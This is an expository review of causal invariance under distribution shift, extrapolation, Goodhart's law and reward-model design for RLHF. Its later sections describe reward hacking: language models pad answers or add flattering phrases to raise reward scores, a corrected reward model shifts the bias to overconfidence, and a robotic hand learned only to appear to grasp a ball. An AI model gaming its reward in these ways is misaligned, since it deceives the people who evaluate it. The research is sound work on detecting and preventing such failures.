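In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were the most accurate in the new population, allowing for statistical error, and the broader selection did better than the strict one. Using only causal features also did not reduce the drop in accuracy between the old population and the new one. In 7 tasks the drop was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones. The strict selection did keep its accuracy better in predicting deaths in hospital, but only because the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone.

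Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the target. Predictions from these features alone were sometimes terrible in the new population, but adding them to the causal features improved predictions in all five tasks. Invariant risk minimization and four related methods could run on eight tasks, and never outperformed standard methods trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt tried invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one.

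The feature sets differ greatly in size, which weakens the comparison. The data on hospital deaths contain 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed 5 as causal. A model with 5 features would probably do worse than one with thousands even if causation had nothing to do with it. But this doesn't justify using only causal features in practice, since anyone who did so would also lose the information in the other features.

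The selections also rest on judgement. Some direct causes were probably missing from the data, and hidden variables may affect both the features and the target, in which case invariance no longer follows from the theory. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they probably misclassified some features, so they checked whether moving single features in or out would change the conclusion, and also tried 500 random selections for each task. The only notable exception to the conclusion was in predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tests improved predictions for the new population. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't favour causal features either.

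### Were the changes too mild?

Nastl and Hardt accept the worst-case theorem but doubt that its assumptions describe ordinary data. In their simulations, causal features gave the best predictions only after a strong shift. Real populations may instead contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same features have the same chances of each outcome in both populations, the best predictor for one is also the best for the other, whether or not it uses causal features. The timetable reform was such a change, and the weights of 1/2 and 1/2 still gave the best predictions after it.

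*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift that earlier work on benchmarks had distinguished. A *diversity shift* introduces inputs unlike those in the training data but doesn't change the process that generates the data. A *correlation shift* weakens or reverses a misleading correlation, as the coloured digits did. Invariant methods have an obvious advantage only under a correlation shift. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that an analysis accompanying a newer collection of images found that the older collections covered only a narrow range of shifts. This supports the complaint that the benchmarks didn't test plain training hard enough, but it also suggests that researchers who gather data from different places don't often find a correlation that reverses completely.

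The choice of training data can also hide the problem. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a third training environment to the coloured digits. Programs still do very badly on the reversed test if colour misleads in the same direction in all three environments, but the worst result is much closer to the typical one if the third environment contains a reversal.

Another explanation is that many prediction tasks are already causal. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested that when people label photographs, the picture causes the label, so ordinary training learns a stable relationship without any special penalty. *When Shift Happens* (2025) tests a similar idea on simulated tables of data with 50 features, varying the share that cause the target. Standard models still performed well when many features were effects of the target, and no method was best in every setting,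 so the direction of causation can't be the whole explanation.

Some recent work does report gains from causal knowledge. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports that a model restricted to causal variables stayed accurate for patients aged 76 and over after training on younger ones. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal diagram to construct new features from existing ones. In artificial shifts, its accuracy fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest rivals, but those shifts preserved the causal mechanisms by design, which favours a causal method. More convincingly, it kept 91–95% of its accuracy when its developers moved it from California to other American states, or from 2014 to 2018. But the system uses the diagram as a guide and does not limit itself to direct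 causes, so its success is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why plain training so often does better on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and invariant features may predict the new target only weakly. They study an analyst who can also use a few labelled cases from the new population to choose among candidate predictors. In linear models, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the next best. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the better predictor.

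Suppose an inspector has to choose between hours alone and the weights of 1/2 and 1/2 in a district where coaching may have raised scores. If coaching added 3 points, the errors are 1 and 2.75, and the inspector could find out which predictor is better by directly measuring the understanding of a few pupils. If it added 1.5 points, the errors are 1 and 1.06, and the inspector would need to measure about 28 times as many pupils. Causal knowledge therefore helps most after a large shift, when a wrong choice also adds the most error.

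### Predicting a target and changing it

Rothenhäusler and colleagues stress that robust prediction and causal estimation can be different goals. In their example, a coefficient of about 1.29 predicted best after a moderate shift, but an official who wants to know the effect of an extra hour of teaching needs the causal coefficient, which is 1.

High blood pressure may help identify people with diabetes in many populations, but if it does so only because diabetes raises blood pressure, lowering blood pressure won't prevent diabetes. None of Nastl and Hardt's tests changed a feature to see what happened to the target, so their results don't support trying to change a target by changing its effects.

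If anything, the results show that a feature's predictive success in new settings is weak evidence that changing the feature would change the target. In all five tasks that included effects of the target, those effects improved predictions for the new population.

Acting on a prediction can also be an intervention. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting pneumonia deaths as a task where causal methods may help. In one well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that links asthma to a lower risk of death predicts well as long as doctors keep doing this. If a hospital used the model to send patients with asthma home, they would miss the treatment that made the prediction true.

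Even when a feature is known to be a cause, changing it may not have the same effect everywhere. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. An official in a third state who wants to cut class sizes needs to know what made the difference, for example whether schools had to hire less experienced teachers to staff the extra classes.

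## Does a tested relationship hold when it is pushed to extremes?

Suppose an experiment shows that up to two extra hours of mathematics a week improve pupils' understanding, and a ministry then tells schools to add as many hours as they can. This could go wrong in three ways. First, tired pupils may gain less from each further hour and eventually lose ground. The relationship would then be a curve, and the experiment covered only a part that looked straight. Second, the mechanism itself may break. Overworked teachers might resign, and their replacements might teach so badly that even the original two hours stop helping. Third, schools may add hours in a way that the experiment didn't test, such as by relabelling other parts of the school day as mathematics lessons.

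An experiment over a wider range could show that the relationship bends. It could also show that the relationship breaks, but perhaps only by causing the break. No experiment on longer lessons would show what happens when schools relabel lunch as lesson time. Most of the theory deals with bends, which can do a lot of damage even without a break.

### A curve that looks like a line

Let a lever $x$ affect a target $G$ as follows:

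$$G = x - 0.05x^2.$$

An analyst tests values of $x$ between 0 and 2 and fits the line $0.9x$, which is never off by more than 0.05 in that range. If other influences make individual observations vary with a standard deviation of 1, the analyst would need about 35,000 observations, spread evenly over the range, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true relationship is curved. At $x = 30$, the line predicts 27, but the true value is −15.

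Going outside the tested range is not always a mistake. The target keeps rising until $x = 10$, where it reaches 5. Pushing further lowers it, but even at $x = 18$ it is as high as it was at $x = 2$.

Random trials would almost never get that far. Suppose $x$ starts at 1 and depends on 2,900 small settings, each of which raises or lowers it by 0.01. If someone chooses every setting by tossing a coin, the ups and downs mostly cancel. About 94% of such trials land between 0 and 2, and fewer than one in ten million go above 4. An optimizer that maximises $0.9x$ turns every setting up, which brings $x$ to 30. A million random trials would have given no warning of this, even though they had tried each individual setting the optimizer uses.

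### What can be learned outside the tested range

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that an analyst who knows the effect of $x$ perfectly within the tested range can conclude nothing about its effect outside that range by assuming only that the relationship is continuous. For any prediction rule, some continuous curve fits the same data and makes the rule's error arbitrarily large.

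The analyst can predict values beyond the tested range if they assume that the curve belongs to a family, such as straight lines or quadratics, whose members are fully determined by their values within that range. A weaker assumption, that the slope never exceeds some limit, leaves a range of possible values that widens with distance from the data. The table applies several assumptions to the example.

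| Assumption about the curve | Conclusion about the target at $x = 30$ (true value −15) |
|---|---|
| It is continuous | Any value is possible |
| Its slope is never steeper than 2 in either direction | Between −54 and 58 |
| It continues in a straight line from $x = 2$ | 24 |
| It is a quadratic, fitted to 35,000 noisy observations | About −15, give or take 29 |

The straight-line assumption gives a precise answer that is badly wrong. Christiansen and colleagues base a method on this assumption, which they consider reasonable when nobody has better background knowledge. The quadratic assumption is true here, but small errors in the fitted curvature cause very large errors in the prediction by the time $x$ reaches 30.

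More data of the same kind would narrow that last margin but can't show which assumption is right. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that observational data alone cannot verify an assumption about values outside their range. If a policy never takes an action in some situation, running the policy longer won't reveal the action's effect there, according to *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026). To estimate that effect, someone has to try the action or assume a link between its effect and the effects of other actions. People can make such an assumption without noticing, because a linear regression extrapolates by default, as *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) points out.

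### Borrowing variation from inside the system

Data can sometimes provide evidence about actions more extreme than any that were taken. Suppose doctors have prescribed doses of a drug between 0 and 2, and its effect depends only on its concentration in the blood. Patients break the drug down at different speeds, so some of those on a dose of 2 have the concentration that an average patient would have on a dose of 4. Their results are evidence about how an average patient would respond to a dose of 4, even though nobody has prescribed it.

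Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, turn this idea into a method. Let $a$ be the dose, $z$ the concentration and $v$ the patient's deviation from average:

$$z = a + v, \qquad y = \ell(z) + u.$$

The outcome $y$ can depend on $z$ through any smooth curve $\ell$. To predict the effect of a dose of 4, the analyst adds each patient's $v$ to 4, reads the curve at the resulting concentration and averages the results. Patients with a high $v$ may also be sicker for unrelated reasons, so the analyst includes $v$ as a second predictor when estimating the curve. Simply regressing the outcome on the dose would not be enough.

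This is possible because the method assumes that the dose has a linear effect on the concentration. If the gut absorbs a smaller share of large doses, the method uses the wrong part of the curve. The theory also requires that $v$ can take any value. A normal distribution technically satisfies this, but if $v$ has a standard deviation of 1, nobody on a dose of 2 will have a concentration of 30. In practice, the method extends the usable range by only a few standard deviations.

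Saengkyongam and colleagues also handle the case where the analyst can't measure $z$ and has only readings that depend on it in an unknown way. They train a neural network to find a summary of the readings that responds linearly to the action. In simulations with 10,000 observations, they trained on actions between −1 and 1 and tested on actions between −3 and −1. Their method's errors were far smaller than those of a network that predicted the outcome directly from the action. But they generated the data to fit their assumptions, so these results don't show how often real systems satisfy those assumptions.

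Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, use random variation in a similar way, but assume that it enters before the curve:

$$y = g(x + \eta) \quad \text{instead of} \quad y = g(x) + \eta.$$

Suppose an oven's true heat differs from its dial setting by a random amount $\eta$ with a standard deviation of 1. If more heat always makes bread browner, the loaf at the 84th percentile of browning with the dial at 2 was baked at a true heat of 3. It is as brown as a typical loaf with the dial at 3, so an analyst can predict that result without turning the dial that far. But if the oven is accurate and the variation comes from a poor instrument for measuring colour, a high reading at 2 gives no information about a heat of 3.

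Engression fits the whole distribution of outcomes, because the average alone would hide this information. More noise of the right kind lets it extrapolate further. It assumes that the curve always goes in the same direction, which is plausible for browning but not for taste, since burnt bread tastes worse. The target in the quadratic example also changes direction, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it. Shen and Meinshausen show for quadratic models that engression extrapolates in a straight line when the noise enters after the curve. They regard this as a useful baseline, since ordinary nonlinear regression can be wrong by any amount, but a straight line also led the optimizer to 30.

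Later methods replace these assumptions with others. *ANGLE* (2026), which adapts engression to outcomes measured as angles, assumes curves so smooth that any stretch of one determines the rest. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several recent guarantees and notes that each holds under a specific assumption about structure. An engineer choosing among these methods has to use knowledge from outside the data to decide which assumption suits the system.

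### Choosing options by an imperfect score

The relationship between a proxy and its target can also change at extreme values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy $M$ that equals the target $G$ plus a gap $\xi$. They represent optimization as keeping only the options whose proxy exceeds a threshold. They find that the effect of raising the threshold on the target depends mainly on the *tail* of the gap, meaning how quickly very large gaps become rare.

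Suppose the target is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the gap is unrelated to it and averages 0.5. The table shows the average target among the options that clear each bar. Without selection, that average is 0.5.

| Distribution of the gap | Bar at 1.33 | Bar at 2 | Bar at 5 | Bar at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Exponential | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
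| Power law (chance of a gap above $y$ is $1/(3y)^3$) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

An option with a target of 1 needs a gap of at least 19 to clear a bar of 20, while one with a target of 0 needs a gap of at least 20. Under the power law, gaps above 19 are only 1.17 times as common as gaps above 20, so the option with the higher target has almost no advantage. Under the exponential distribution, it is 7.4 times as likely to clear the bar, however high the bar is. Under the normal distribution, its advantage grows without limit as the bar rises.

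El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. The harm in the last row is limited because heavy selection loses only what moderate selection gained.

A high correlation between proxy and target gives little protection against a heavy tail. As a rough rule for heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top half of the options if the correlation is 0.9 and at least the top 14% if it is 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the target and the gap between proxy and target are both normally distributed, their formula implies that at a correlation of 0.99 one could select as narrowly as about one option in 50 billion before the proxy loses much of its value. An analyst with a few hundred ordinary cases can estimate the correlation well but can hardly tell the heavy-tailed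 case from the normal one, because they differ in events too rare to appear in the sample.

The target can also become arbitrarily bad if the gap between proxy and target depends on the target's value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the gap averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is thickest where the target is worst. Requiring higher proxy scores then selects worse and worse options. Checking the proxy's average error and variance would not reveal the problem.

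*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) further examines dependence between the target and the gap. If the two are jointly normal and the target varies more than the gap, the target keeps rising with the proxy even when target and gap are correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign* because the proxy becomes less and less informative among the top options without harming the target. The condition on the variances is stricter than necessary. By their formula, the target rises with the proxy whenever the target's variance plus its covariance with the gap is positive, and falls when that sum is negative. If the target has a variance of 1, the gap has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point on the proxy goes with a quarter of a point less of the target. But the proxy and the target would then already move in opposite directions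 in ordinary data, so a routine check would catch the problem.

In their other case, the gap is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the target is near zero, as it might if the worst candidates cheat the most. The average target then falls to its minimum as the bar rises, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. Doubling a high bar cuts the average target to about a quarter with a tail parameter of 3, and to about an eighth with the lighter tail of 4. So the result depends on which options have the large gaps as well as on how heavy the tail is.

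El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger of pushing a proxy to extremes with a simulated recommender system whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy is the satisfaction predicted by designers who underestimate how easily users become hooked. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score. But the version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that a toy model like this is not strong evidence about real recommenders.

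### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how a real learned proxy fails. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores from both reward models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

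They measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of a standard measure of how far the language model's answers have moved from where they began. For *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

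The best-of-n curve has the same form as the quadratic example, which used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, and it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If target and gap had been independent and normal, the gold score could not have started to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of $n$ up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The extrapolation succeeded, but it covered a smaller range than the values of $n$ suggest, because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$ and rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline gentler. Larger language models overoptimized about as much as smaller ones.

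These figures come from GPT-3-generation models and use a machine substitute for human judgement, so the coefficients are mainly of historical interest. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. The curves describe increasing amounts of one kind of optimization, and manipulation would be a different intervention that nobody had tested.

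### Limits on optimization

The simplest protection is to stay within the tested range. In the quadratic example, this means stopping at $x = 2$, where the target is 1.8, and giving up the 5 available at $x = 10$. The tested range is also hard to define when there are many levers. Suppose two levers affect a target through $x + y - xy$, and each was tested from 0 to 2 with the other held at zero. Each test showed a gain of 2, but setting both levers to 2 gives zero. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies when tests of one variable at a time can predict such combinations, and its results again depend on assumptions about how the noise enters. Without those assumptions, staying within the tested range means using only combinations that have been tested.

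A softer limit is a penalty on distance from familiar behaviour. Suppose the optimizer maximises $0.9x - c(x-1)^2$, where 1 is the usual value of $x$. With $c = 0.05$ it stops at 10, the best point. With $c = 0.5$ it stops at 1.9 and gains little, and with $c = 0.02$ it goes to 23.5, where the target has fallen to −4.1. Choosing $c$ well requires knowing roughly where the curve turns, which the analyst doesn't know.

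In the 2022 experiments, a penalty of this kind acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score that the language model reached at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. They also noted that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while using little of the distance budget. The problem is worse when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 proof that, in this case, some policy always combines an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a low penalty and a low true reward. A system could do this by behaving normally in all but one answer in a thousand, if that answer received an enormous false score.

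A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimization by probability instead of distance. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of options from a trusted source, such as things people ordinarily do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same selection. If the coin-toss settings are the trusted source and $q$ is 1%, $x$ averages about 2.4 and the target about 2.1. Even with $q$ at one in a million, $x$ averages only 3.7 and the target 3.0.

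No outcome becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the source. With $q$ at 1%, an accident that ordinarily happens once in 10,000 choices happens at most once in 100. This limit holds however wrong the score is. Whether once in 100 is acceptable depends on the accident, and if the system makes many choices in a row, these factors of $1/q$ can multiply. The quantilizer also can't find good options that its source almost never produces, such as $x = 10$.

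Retesting as $x$ increases gives up less of the possible gain. An analyst who raises $x$ in small steps and measures the target at each one will see the slope fall from 0.8 at $x = 2$ to 0.2 at $x = 8$, and can stop near the peak. Testing a wider range also reduces the number of observations needed to detect the curve, from about 2,200 for values from 0 to 4 to about 60 for values from 0 to 10.

*Symmetries and Causality* adds that, when a long-term prediction goes beyond the observed range, shorter-term estimates can help choose a few well-placed experiments. In AI training, the equivalent is to collect fresh judgements and retrain the reward model as the system changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same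 amount to the score, but doubles the number of judgements needed if every round uses the same number.

Small steps work when the target declines gradually, shows the decline quickly and recovers if the analyst reverses them. A spring that deforms suddenly gives no warning, and a six-month test will miss harm that a drug does after five years. New judgements also don't help if they share the flaw that the system has learned to exploit. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. People judging it again from the same view would presumably still have approved.

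## What can the test contribute to designing AI objectives?

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Training a language model to get higher scores from the reward model is an intervention, because the training changes the language model's answers in whatever ways raise the score, including ways that were rare or absent in the answers people judged.

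### From preferences to a score

The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people's choices depend on the difference between two rewards. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises this to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

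$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

A reward model's training loss depends on which answer won, whatever the reason. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by always picking the longer answer. In their training data, about 60% of winning answers were longer. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists formatting, confidence and agreement with the user as other attributes that reward models can favour over correctness.

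Length can earn reward even if raters care only about content. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where a hidden factor makes answers both better and longer, and the reward model measures content imperfectly. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose quality and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The model's measurement of quality has an independent error of variance 1, and everything is normally distributed. The best prediction of quality is then 3/7 of the measurement plus 2/7 of the length.

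Length gets a weight of 2/7 only because the reading is inexact and length provides extra information about quality. A language model can therefore pad its answer with 3.5 units of length and raise its score by 1 without changing the quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the *causal* variant of Goodhart's law, in which proxy and target are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the target. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of that weight more precise.

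### What invariance requires of a score

A reward model's score for an answer should stay the same when someone changes only an irrelevant attribute, and it should change when someone changes a cause of the answer's quality. The second requirement is needed because a reward model that gives every answer the same score meets the first.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) states the first requirement as *counterfactual invariance*. This means that $r(T(z)) = r(T(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$ of the irrelevant attribute, where $T(z)$ is the prompt and answer as they would have been if that attribute had taken the value $z$. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies a closely related failure, in which a change that preserves meaning reverses the model's preference between two answers.

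The table compares three scores in the invented example.

| Score | Squared error on ordinary answers | Effect of 3.5 units of padding |
|---|---|---|
| 3/7 of the reading plus 2/7 of the length | 0.43 | +1 |
| 1/2 of the reading | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3/7 of the reading minus 3/14 of the length | 0.68 | −0.75 |

Only the score in the second row meets both requirements. It is slightly less accurate than the first on ordinary answers, so a developer who chose between them by that accuracy would pick the first, which rewards padding. The third row shows the best score that is statistically independent of length, and it penalises padding.

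### Penalising dependence on a named attribute

Shortening an answer without changing anything else is hard, so Wang and colleagues replace invariance with a condition they can check in existing data. They sort answers into bins by an unwanted attribute, such as length, and penalise the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bins. A *conditional* version does this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

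They tested both versions with Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta. In one test, they planted a bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. Other tests used reviews in which a topic, such as price, was correlated with positive opinions. The table gives results for the language models trained with each reward model.

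| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 answers contained the planted phrase | Bias towards "positive" when a Yelp review mentions price | Accuracy on IMDB reviews that mention the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 18.9 | 73.9% |
| Independence penalty | 62.6% | 6.9 | 88.0% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% | 0.5 | 57.6% |

The conditional penalty removed most of the planted flattery but made the model much worse at judging film reviews. The penalty must have removed useful information along with the bias.

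Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance. In the invented example it isn't even necessary, because good answers really are longer, so the score that ignores length is still correlated with it. An independence penalty would therefore reject that score in favour of the one in the third row. Their causal diagram excludes this case by implying that whatever length doesn't affect is unrelated to length. They also found that stronger penalties led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher, which could mean that the bias had gone or had reversed.

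Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the unwanted attributes. Their method splits the model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part only. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training changes the summary to make those predictions fail. They tested the method on mathematics and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and report more accurate reward models, better language models trained with them, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

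But the training objective doesn't distinguish causes of quality from anything else that predicts preferences. If raters usually chose longer answers, length would be useful in the first part, and the second network would help remove it from the other part. The method also limits how much information the first part can hold, which may explain why it still reduced these biases.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

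Liu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had earlier tried to handle unnamed attributes by shuffling answers between prompts. They treat anything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact. In their training data, an answer written for the prompt beats one written for another, and two answers to other prompts tie. Since the borrowed answers may be long, bold or cheerful, the reward model is trained on many cases where the winner doesn't depend on these attributes.

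They trained Gemma-2-9b-it on about 700,000 original preference pairs, then on a set that added the shuffled pairs an ordinary reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. Accuracy on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but the score on reasoning problems fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Language models trained with the new reward model wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. After a correction for length, these models won 52% of comparisons against GPT-4 instead of 33%.

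Liu and colleagues claim to prove that training on the shuffled pairs removes the influence of artifacts. The proof is too optimistic, since the original pairs are still in the data. A flexible model could ignore length when both answers are off the topic and still reward length when both are on the topic. In practice, the method did help with an artifact they planted. When they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in training, the new reward model was less likely than the ordinary one to select answers with that phrase.

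### Editing one quality at a time

The second requirement needs answers that differ in a cause of quality. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, generate them with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists what makes an answer to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of these attributes, and the better version counts as the winner.
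3. The method pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.

The third step is meant to cancel side effects of the second. If the clearer version is also longer, the third step gives the reward model examples in which the same difference in length earns no reward.

Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits and trained several reward models on the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the reward models based on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly.

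| Training method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Shuffled answers | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that should not affect the ranking. But on difficult chat it did worse than shuffling in three of the other five comparisons, scoring 61.7% against 64.8% with a Qwen model, for example. Shuffling also had inconsistent effects. It lowered the safety score and raised the reasoning score here, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues had found with different training data.

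Benchmarks can contain the same misleading cues as training data. *UNMASK* (2026) found such cues in RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted the preferred answer, and in mathematics, a teacherly opening was also predictive. A reward model could therefore score well by relying on these cues. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, many reward models did close to no better than guessing on hard cases where style didn't help identify the better answer.

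### What the preference data must contain

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives three conditions that are sufficient, though not always necessary, for a reward model trained on recorded choices to predict how people would respond to a changed answer. First, each recorded choice is what that person would choose when shown that pair. Second, nothing unmeasured influences both which answers people see and what they prefer. Third, the features that matter appear in every combination, at least occasionally.

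The last condition is a problem even when every feature is a real part of quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. They then tested the reward models on new answers where the two were negatively correlated.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar answers | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
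|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

These answers come from UltraFeedback, where the actual correlation is 0.63. A test on similar answers would hardly show the problem, since accuracy on them falls by less than 2 points.

The condition about unmeasured influences fails when people rate answers to their own questions. Medical experts may ask about obscure diseases and also like technical language, so a reward model could wrongly predict that everyone wants jargon in answers about those diseases. In a second experiment, some simulated raters judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models were right less than 55% of the time on the other type. Mixing the prompts helped, and so did a training method that discouraged the model from relying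 on the type of prompt.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that developers deliberately vary the features of answers when they collect preferences, and suggest asking raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested the use of reasons with simulated robots. In training, good attempts at a task had a blue background and poor ones a grey one. A reward model trained with stated reasons was still right 79% of the time on one task and 90% on another after the backgrounds stopped being informative.

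### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a reward model gives length and confident wording a weight of 1 each, though neither improves an answer. In ordinary answers, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5 because longer answers contain more qualifications. Training with the usual penalty for moving away from ordinary answers, at a strength of 1, raises the average of each by 0.5. If the designer removes the weight on length and retrains from the same starting point, average length ends up 0.5 below its level in ordinary answers, but average confidence ends up 1 above its level, twice the previous increase. An inspection of the reward model would show only that the length bias had gone, because the weight on confidence hasn't changed.

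In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this in a real system. They trained a small Llama model against a published reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

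They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the designer knows the real quality of every answer in the set, because training produces answers outside that set. In a survey of 30 published corrections, they found none that reported enough evidence to show it had succeeded.

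Lamparth and colleagues propose optimizing against the corrected reward model and measuring what happens to several attributes, including ones the correction didn't target. Liu and colleagues did part of this when they used their reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and reported length as well as quality. Lamparth and colleagues would also measure confidence, flattery and correctness, and repeat the test with at least two starting models.

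### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Padding makes a response longer without making it better, but a set of instructions can be too short to follow. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best length also depends on the task, since people want a summary to be more concise than a story. An invariance penalty that treats all length as irrelevant would therefore remove part of what the objective should target.

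Even methods that don't name irrelevant attributes make assumptions about which ones are irrelevant. Shuffling and Crome's ties treat a difference between two answers as irrelevant if it remains when both are paired with an unrelated question. But an insult or dangerous advice is bad whatever the question was. Labelling two off-topic answers as a tie when only one contains an insult teaches the reward model to ignore insults. Crome's large gain in safety suggests that its other training pairs can outweigh this effect.

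Crome also leaves the choice of good attributes to a language model, which may share the biases it is supposed to remove. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts neurons linked to five chosen biases, including length, exclamation marks and bold text, but acknowledges that this may not work for others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for candidate biases. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six in one reward model after checking them with edited answers. Training on data aimed at such biases made three reward models more resistant to them. A person still has to judge whether each candidate is a bias or a legitimate preference.

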